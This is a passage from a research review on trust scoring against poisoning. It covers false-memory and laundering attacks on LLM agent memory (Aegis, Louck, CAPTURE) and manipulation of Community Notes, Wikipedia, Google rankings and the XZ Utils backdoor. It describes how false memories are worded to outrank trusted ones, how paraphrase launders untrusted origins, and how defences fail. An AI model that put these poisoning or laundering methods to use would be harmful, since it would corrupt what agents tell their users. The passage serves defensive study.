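Karunanidhi tested channel trust in Aegis, a memory system that his own company develops. Aegis gives each memory a fixed trust value according to its channel: 0 for untrusted sources such as web pages, 0.7 for the user's own conversations, and up to 1.0 for system settings. Sources can't earn a higher value over time, so an attacker gains no trust by behaving honestly at first.

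The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question appears somewhere in about 50 sessions of chat history. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short, ordinary exchanges that asserted a wrong answer, such as that the user had 15 playlists instead of 20. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the stored text. They contained no instructions, and the model wrote them in one attempt without testing them against the system. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300.

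Aegis screens every memory before storing it, but it rejected none of the 360. The full version did catch 83.2% of a standard set of attacks that hide instructions in tool outputs. The abstract pairs this figure with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless text containing suspicious words, but the detailed results give 3.5% for the full version and 1.5% for a simpler one. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter wouldn't help, because nothing in the wording distinguishes a false number of playlists from a true one, so the filter would need to have the correct number already.

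So the defence has to work at retrieval, where Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum:

rank score = similarity weight × similarity to the question + trust weight × channel trust + smaller terms

An untrusted memory loses 0.7 on channel trust compared with one from the user's conversations. If the smaller terms are equal, it still ranks higher when its advantage in similarity exceeds

trust weight × 0.7 / similarity weight

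With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, a memory's higher trust score can offset a similarity advantage of up to 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so they easily outranked the trusted memories. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, which raised the limit to 0.544.

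| Condition | Accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept | False memories in retrieved text | False memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust weight | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, default trust weight | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, larger trust weight | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

The default setting did not measurably change accuracy. It moved some false memories out of first place, but they still made up a fifth of the text the model read before answering.

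The larger weight seems partly successful against false memories, but it fails when true information arrives through an untrusted channel. In another test, Karunanidhi labelled the exchanges containing the correct answers as untrusted and added no false memories. Accuracy fell from 0.8583 without the trust weight to 0.0417 with the larger weight, because the system then retrieved none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions. The model responded that it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers, which is safer than answering wrongly, but the memory had become almost useless.

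The loss depends on how much of the useful evidence carries the untrusted label. If it's 10%, Karunanidhi expects the system to fail on about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. In a more favourable test, about a fifth of the stored text was harmless, untrusted and irrelevant to the questions. The larger weight raised accuracy under attack from 0.3167 to 0.7000, partly because it also removed this distracting text.

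The larger weight also blocked honest evidence more completely than it blocked the attack. In the test without false memories, it excluded every piece of untrusted evidence. In the original attack, false memories still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text, or about 1.3 of the 15 memories retrieved for each question. An attacker can word a statement to resemble the question, while honest web pages and tool outputs are not written to match it.

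Karunanidhi suggests replacing the weight with a quota, which would reserve some places for untrusted memories and cap their number. He hasn't built or tested one. A quota would keep genuine evidence available, but it would have to be small. The undefended system retrieved only three false memories among 15, and those were enough to reduce accuracy to 0.300. A quota of three would have let all three through.

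### Measuring what remains useful

Most studies of memory poisoning report the attack success rate, or how often the attacker gets the intended result. An empty memory would have a perfect rate of zero. In the hospital test, for example, GPT-4o-mini stored no poisoned notes, but it also stored nothing useful. Karunanidhi instead reports the share of clean accuracy that remains after the attack, which was 56% with the larger weight (0.475 divided by 0.850).

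Measuring accuracy only under attack can miss the harm a defence does when there is no attack. The fall from 0.8583 to 0.0417 appeared only in a test without false memories. Tests should therefore compare results with and without the defence, both when there is an attack and when there isn't. Some useful information should also arrive through channels that the defence distrusts, as happens in practice whenever an agent looks something up on the web.

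All of Karunanidhi's results come from one memory system and one model reading the memories. A model that abstained less often might have lost even more accuracy, and the attacker didn't adapt to the defence. The measured loss of accuracy from false memories is therefore probably a lower bound for this system.

### Laundering an untrusted origin

Channel labels protect a memory only while they stay attached to the information. If an agent summarises an untrusted web page and the system labels the saved summary as the agent's own work, the attacker's claim gains trust without any honest conduct. When Singh passed false statements through a trusted tool in this way, attack success rose from 0% back to 100%. It returned to 0% only when the statements kept the low trust of their original source. The simulation assumed that the system could preserve this low trust.

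Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and identifies three ways it can happen: the agent paraphrases untrusted material, a trusted tool repeats it, or several untrusted items appear to confirm one another. The third is similar to Sybil collusion, but uses planted notes instead of fake accounts.

Louck used a program to check every possible state of a small model of an agent's memory, with three stored items and at most two sessions. In this model, reworded untrusted material can trigger an action under any rule that bases trust on an item's content or on a record of derivation that paraphrasing can erase. Louck's alternative permanently records each item's origin when the agent stores it. Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, however harmless the new wording looks. An untrusted item can influence a payment or another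 important action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that exact action.

This alternative passed the check in all 3,270 states that the model could reach. An argument worked out partly by hand extends the result to memories of any size. In tests with eight leading language models, no attack succeeded against the alternative, while laundering attacks on other kinds of defence succeeded up to 68% of the time. Louck names Bhardwaj's system as an example of a defence that laundering defeats. But the trust-scoring defence in the main comparison across models is a language model that judges content, so the 68% doesn't measure how well scores for writers resist laundering.

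The guarantee assumes that the system labels every item's origin correctly when it stores the item. Louck requires two sources so that one compromised channel can't approve untrusted material on its own. But under the published procedure, a detail that comes only from a trusted tool needs no confirmation, so a trusted tool that turns malicious can cause harm immediately. Louck acknowledges that a fully compromised tool is the main remaining risk. Although the system keeps no trust score, an attacker could still earn trust by offering a reliable tool for a year, until a designer decides to add it to the trusted list.

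Louck's guarantee also covers only important actions, such as making payments, changing settings and sending data elsewhere. The agent may still use untrusted memories, with their origin shown, when it answers a question, so the guarantee would not prevent an answer that gives the wrong number of playlists.

Wu and colleagues tested an attack that forges the origin of a note so that it looks like the agent's own. Attack success rose from zero to at most 0.30, with 15 poisoned notes. It stayed below the 0.75 measured without the defence because their score also penalises text that resembles an instruction. This penalty would probably do little against Karunanidhi's false statements, which contain no instructions.

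### Telling a change of mind from an attack

Even a correct label doesn't settle every case, because people do change their minds. If an assistant knows that a user likes detailed explanations and then reads that the user now wants short ones, the new statement may come from the user or from text in a shared file. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on any rule that looks only at the channel and at how long ago something last confirmed the old preference:

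share of false updates accepted + share of genuine updates rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how different false updates look from genuine ones on those two features, after the attacker has imitated genuine updates as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If δ is 0.3, a rule that accepts only 10% of false updates will also reject at least 60% of genuine ones. An attacker can lower δ by waiting until a change of mind would look natural.

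Hossain and colleagues built a system, also called CAPTURE, that takes the whole history into account. It stores lasting preferences, preferences for one project and short-term goals separately, with decay rates that correspond to half-lives of about 69 days, 7 days and 1.4 days. This avoids some of the trouble with a single decay rate, since a record of an old allergy needn't fade as fast as last week's travel plans. The system replaces a lasting preference only after repeated strong evidence. It quarantines doubtful claims so that they can't affect answers, and deletes them after about 14 days unless something corroborates them.

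The main test used 480 artificial conversations from 96 simulated users. In the last column, the attacker knows the system and searches for wording it is likely to accept.

| Method | Poisoning succeeds | Genuine changes followed | Poisoning succeeds, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% | not tested |
| Accept only the user's channel | 20.0% | 74.1% | 22.1% |
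| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 24.7% |

CAPTURE follows almost as many genuine changes as the rule that favours recent statements, with far less poisoning. But when the attacker adapts, the success rate against CAPTURE more than doubles, and the simple channel rule then does slightly better, though the difference is within the margin of error. The channel rule gives the attacker little to adapt to. It is weak against text that a user copies from a document into the conversation, because that text arrives with the user's label. Before adaptation, this kind of laundering succeeded 43.6% of the time against the channel rule and 17.5% against CAPTURE. With adaptation, its success rate against CAPTURE rose to 38.1%.

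Most of the improvement over the simpler methods comes from training on labelled examples. A more conventional model trained on the same labels held poisoning to 15.9%, and to 27.9% against the adaptive attacker. Attacks by twelve outside testers succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the channel rule, so CAPTURE's lead doesn't depend entirely on attacks its designers wrote.

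The conversations lasted only 12 to 20 turns, too few to test the effect of an attacker who repeats a claim for months. Such an attacker might supply the corroboration that releases a claim from quarantine. Hossain and colleagues prove that using the full history can reduce errors against a fixed attacker, but their proof doesn't guarantee an improvement against one who also shapes the history.

CAPTURE can also ask the user, who may have information the attacker does not control. It did so in 7.8% of interactions in the main test. Hossain and colleagues show that asking beats every rule that decides without asking when the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is smaller than the error of the best such rule. They also replayed the real conversation histories of 40 people with attacks added, using the participants' stored labels to answer every question without error. A busy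 user who approves a question without reading it would give the attacker the confirmation that the system requested.

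## Cases from systems in public use

Researchers invented the attackers in all of these tests, but real attackers target several public systems that give people influence based on a good record. Four of these systems provide usable evidence: X's fact-checking programme, Wikipedia, Google Search and the open-source project XZ Utils.

### How Community Notes judges its raters

Community Notes lets volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, propose short corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

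Newcomers to Community Notes have to rate notes before they can write any. Twitter introduced the rule in 2022, when the programme was still called Birdwatch, in *birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes*. A contributor starts with a Rating Impact of zero and can write notes once it reaches five. According to the programme's guide, quoted by Social Media Today, contributors raise it by rating notes that have no verdict yet and helping to identify the good and bad ones. Applicants also needed a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* reported that Twitter later extended the rating requirement to existing contributors, saying it had greatly improved the average note.

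A separate score decides whether someone's ratings count in the second round of scoring. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, documentation that dates from 2024 or earlier, gives the formula:

rater score = (ratings that matched the verdict − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / valid ratings

A rating is normally valid only if the rater cast it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had any verdict. The note must also eventually receive a verdict. The second round excludes raters who score below 0.66. Authors must also have at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one, and deleting Not Helpful notes doesn't improve the ratio.

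Raters earn trust quickly under this formula. A newcomer needs ten ratings, only one of which has to be valid, so a single lucky match produces a perfect score. The formula has no forgetting factor, so after 100 matching ratings, a rater can get 51 wrong before falling below 0.66. The formula penalizes support for abuse much more heavily, and a rater needs about 30 otherwise perfect ratings to absorb one such rating.

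### Manufacturing agreement

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, simulated an attack on the calculation that looks for agreement between opposing sides. It learns a position for each rater, which usually corresponds to political orientation, and predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for that support and the note's helpfulness stays low. A note must have a helpfulness above 0.40 to be displayed.

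An account's position depends on how it has rated notes, so an attacker can set the position by choosing the ratings. Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to predict a note's helpfulness and position from its text, then used the predictions to pick ratings for 100 simulated accounts. After 100 ratings each, the accounts had positions from −0.4 to 0.4. If such accounts all rate one note Helpful, they look like people from opposing sides who agree. The preparation resembles the honest phase of a sleeper attack, except that the ratings only have to be consistent with a point of view.

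They then used X's public data from January 2025 to estimate how many extra ratings each recent note would need to be displayed. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Note's helpfulness before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated Not Helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
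| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes not displayed) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The abstract gives the 10.7% figure, which assumes more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached. The 7.0% figure is better supported.

In rare cases, an attacker who wants to raise a note's score does best by rating it Not Helpful. The system in effect draws a straight line through the raters' positions and ratings, and uses the line's height at position zero as the note's helpfulness score. Suppose every rater so far is at −0.5 and gave the top rating of 1. If an account at −1 now rates the note 0, the line tilts and reaches 2 at position zero. The real calculation discourages steep lines, so the effect is smaller, but a Not Helpful rating can still raise the score.

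Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attack with ten accounts would cost $30.50, based on $3 a month per account for a phone plan and five cents of labour per vote. This leaves out the 1,000 preparatory ratings, which would add $50 at the same rate. Under the published rules, rating old notes would not improve an account's rater score, so the attacker would also have to rate at least a few new notes.

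X has other safeguards that the simulation left out. It looks for accounts that keep voting together, which makes it risky to reuse the same group, and it requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side. In response to this attack, X also began recalculating each note's score from only the ratings it had asked contributors for. If that score differs too much from the original, X doesn't display the note. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000. An attacker can't get around this check by giving accounts a good record, because the attacker no longer chooses which accounts rate the target. But the $3,000 estimate comes from a cost formula, and four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes.

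Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied attackers who try to keep helpful notes from appearing. They ran X's published code on artificial ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The bad raters judged unhelpful notes honestly but voted down helpful ones. When about 12% of raters always behaved this way, even without coordinating, the system displayed only unhelpful notes.

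The rater score worked well while bad raters made up less than about 10% of raters. Above 12%, they changed the verdicts, so their ratings matched the consensus and the filter stopped removing them. Defeating Cairn's scores took a much larger share of liars. The 12% figure depends on how Truong and colleagues assumed people rate notes, and each point in the test came from a single simulation. Even without an attack, their simulated system withheld more than 40% of helpful notes.

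### Asking Telegram subscribers for votes

The campaigns that journalists have observed are much simpler. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center, describes Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025, the channel asked its subscribers to rate a note on one of its X posts as not helpful. The note, which corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, had reached Helpful status within about three hours but lost it about a day later. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar requests from Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

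Nobody has shown that the subscribers' votes caused the change, since notes also lose their status when ordinary contributors see them and add ratings. But a request like this requires neither fake accounts nor a period of honest rating to build trust. Some subscribers may already contribute to Community Notes, with records they earned for other reasons.

Such voters also risk little under the published rules. A vote cast after a note becomes Helpful affects the note's status as much as any other, but if the note stays Helpful, the vote isn't valid and doesn't lower the voter's score. If the note goes back to needing more ratings and stays there, none of its ratings count towards anyone's score. In the January 2025 data, 88.1% of notes still needed more ratings. If the note's status changes to Not Helpful, the votes against it become valid and count as correct.

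Community Notes excludes late ratings to stop people from raising their scores by copying known verdicts. It could count late ratings only when they turn out to be wrong, but this would discourage honest contributors from challenging a verdict.

### Wikipedia's 500 edits and 30 days

Wikipedia uses fixed thresholds instead of a learned score. An account that has made 500 edits and existed for 30 days becomes "extended confirmed" and can then edit pages on some disputed subjects that newer accounts can't. The Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors that settles serious disputes, wrote this restriction into its general procedures and applied it to topics including antisemitism in Poland.

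The threshold is based on the number of edits, regardless of their value. At a minute each, 500 small corrections take a little over eight hours, so most of the burden is the 30-day wait. One person can prepare several accounts during that time.

On Wikipedia, a sockpuppet is an account that someone runs deceptively alongside another. In *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment/Archive 115*, from Wikipedia's record of arbitration requests, an editor reported that one sockpuppet reached the threshold before an administrator blocked it, and that several other suspected accounts had also passed it. The editor expected the threshold to stop hastily made accounts but thought, without giving a count, that most of the disruption came from accounts it wouldn't stop. The editor suggested blocking obvious sockpuppets that used proxies, which hide where a user connects from, until their owners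 privately disclosed who they were.

In May 2025, editors discussed raising the waiting period to 90 days (*Extended confirmed definition*, 2025). The Arbitration Committee had already voted on the same change during a case about Palestine and Israel, where opponents mostly objected that the wider community should decide. A longer wait would hinder someone who opens an account in response to the news much more than someone who keeps a stock of old accounts, because the required number of edits would stay at 500.

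Wikipedia tries to attach trust to the person rather than the account for its most powerful positions. Candidates for administrator must disclose any past accounts, privately if necessary, and administrators who conceal them risk losing the role. The rule depends on someone discovering the connection between accounts, since a candidate with a damaging history has a strong incentive to hide it.

### Buying and renting a website's reputation

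Google ranks pages mostly by signals about each page, but it also uses some signals about the whole site, according to its *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). The post describes two ways to exploit these site-wide signals. In expired domain abuse, someone buys a lapsed web address and uses its old reputation to promote worthless pages, such as casino content on a former medical site. In site reputation abuse, an established site hosts another company's pages with little oversight so that they rank higher than they would elsewhere.

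Whitewashing sheds a bad reputation, while buying a domain acquires someone else's good one. The buyer needs money but doesn't have to build up a record of good conduct. Giving older evidence less weight would reduce the value of a domain that had been empty for years, but it would do little about rented pages, because the host maintains its reputation by continuing to publish useful work.

Google announced both policies on 5 March 2024 and gave sites until 5 May to comply with the site reputation policy. At the end of May it added both abuses to its spam report form, as Search Engine Roundtable noted in *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024). Google's staff were still enforcing the site reputation policy by hand. TheDomains' *google adds expired domains abuse to their report spam tools* (2024) relays a commenter's worry that competitors could use the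 form against someone who buys an old domain and builds a better site on it, a risk that means a system acting on reports also has to check how reliable the reporters are.

Google also had trouble deciding what counts as renting. Its March policy allowed third-party content if the host was closely involved in producing it, so a publisher could have defended rented pages by having its own staff work on them. In June it added guidance that allowed coupon pages if the publisher obtained the coupons directly from shops, but not if an outside service supplied them ready-made. In September it warned that trying to get around the policies could itself lower a site's ranking, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies* (2024). By November, Search Engine Roundtable was reporting that the policy covered rented pages even when the host was involved in the work or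 supervised it.

Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains that moving the offending pages to another established site may cause the same violation there. Moving them to a new domain with no reputation is much less likely to cause one, provided that they follow Google's other rules. The publisher can then ask Google to lift the penalty. Google may therefore still list the same pages if their ranking doesn't depend on an established site's reputation.

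### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free compression software that many Linux systems use. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby until a contributor calling themselves Jia Tan began to help. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events from emails and code records:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
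| 7 February 2022 | Collin adds Jia Tan's work to the code under the contributor's own email address |
| April–June 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complain about slow progress and press for a new maintainer |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly, without going through Collin |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan builds a release for the first time |
| 22 June 2023 | "Hans Jansen" sends changes that the backdoor later depends on |
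| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan hides the backdoor in the project's test files |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0, which activates it |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund finds the backdoor and privately warns Linux distributors |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund warns the public |

A person, not a learned score, granted this trust. Collin had told the mailing list in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. The people pressing him used email addresses that appear nowhere else, so they were probably Sybil identities. Their pressure seems to have worked by wearing down the one person who could grant access.

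The case shows how patient a real attacker can be. Jia Tan took 14 months to gain direct access to the code, then worked on the project for almost 14 more months before adding the backdoor. During that time the project received real improvements and new releases.

The backdoor affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to distant servers. On vulnerable systems, it would have let the attacker run any command without logging in. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explains that Jia Tan split the backdoor in two. Most of the harmful code was in test files, which look like meaningless data. The script that activated this code was only in the packaged releases, so someone who read the public code repository wouldn't have found the script.

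Freund found the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins were using a lot of processing power and that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems. He wasn't investigating Jia Tan. He timed a failed login at 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it. By then, version 5.6.0 had been out for 33 days, and the few Linux distributions that had adopted the new versions had mostly done so in pre-release editions.

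A trust score would probably not have prevented the xz backdoor. Collin says in *xz backdoor* (2024) that removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping eight changes. If Jia Tan had made 100 good changes first, and someone had recognised all eight bad ones immediately, a score starting from Beta(2,1) would still have been 0.92, because it ignores how much harm a single change can do.

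A routine change to systemd, a component of most Linux systems, might have stopped the attack regardless of whom Collin trusted. On 5 March, systemd's developers stopped one of its libraries from loading XZ's code automatically. The backdoor had relied on that library to reach SSH. According to the timeline, the change would probably have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. The timeline also cites speculation that Jia Tan hurried because of the change.

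### Attacks that leave no record

Freund found the XZ backdoor because it added half a second to a login. If its code had been faster, the backdoor might still be in use, and nobody knows how many better-made backdoors are in use now. Any count of caught attackers likewise leaves out those who went undetected. If Wikipedia's administrators block ten long-prepared accounts in a year, perhaps only ten people tried, or perhaps a thousand did and 990 succeeded.

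People who read about the 500-edit requirement and give up don't appear in the records either. A threshold that deters almost everyone could therefore produce the same list of blocked accounts as one that deters nobody.

None of these systems has a comparison group. Twitter said that notes improved after it required new contributors to rate notes before writing them, but it was changing other parts of the programme at the same time. Comparing protected Wikipedia articles with unprotected ones would be even more misleading, because the committee restricts the subjects that attract the most trouble. Even if protection halved attacks, protected articles could still have more of them than unprotected ones. Wikipedia could get better evidence by first introducing a longer wait on randomly chosen subjects, though this would still miss accounts that nobody detects.

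Outsiders can study Community Notes on X because X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. An attacker can use the same data to work out each account's position. Truong and colleagues note that Meta and TikTok, which run similar programmes, don't release their data or algorithms. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, says continued data collection and reporting are still needed to check Meta's protections against people who try to game its notes. Without that data, outsiders can't tell whether Meta's programme has had no coordinated rating or Meta hasn't reported it.
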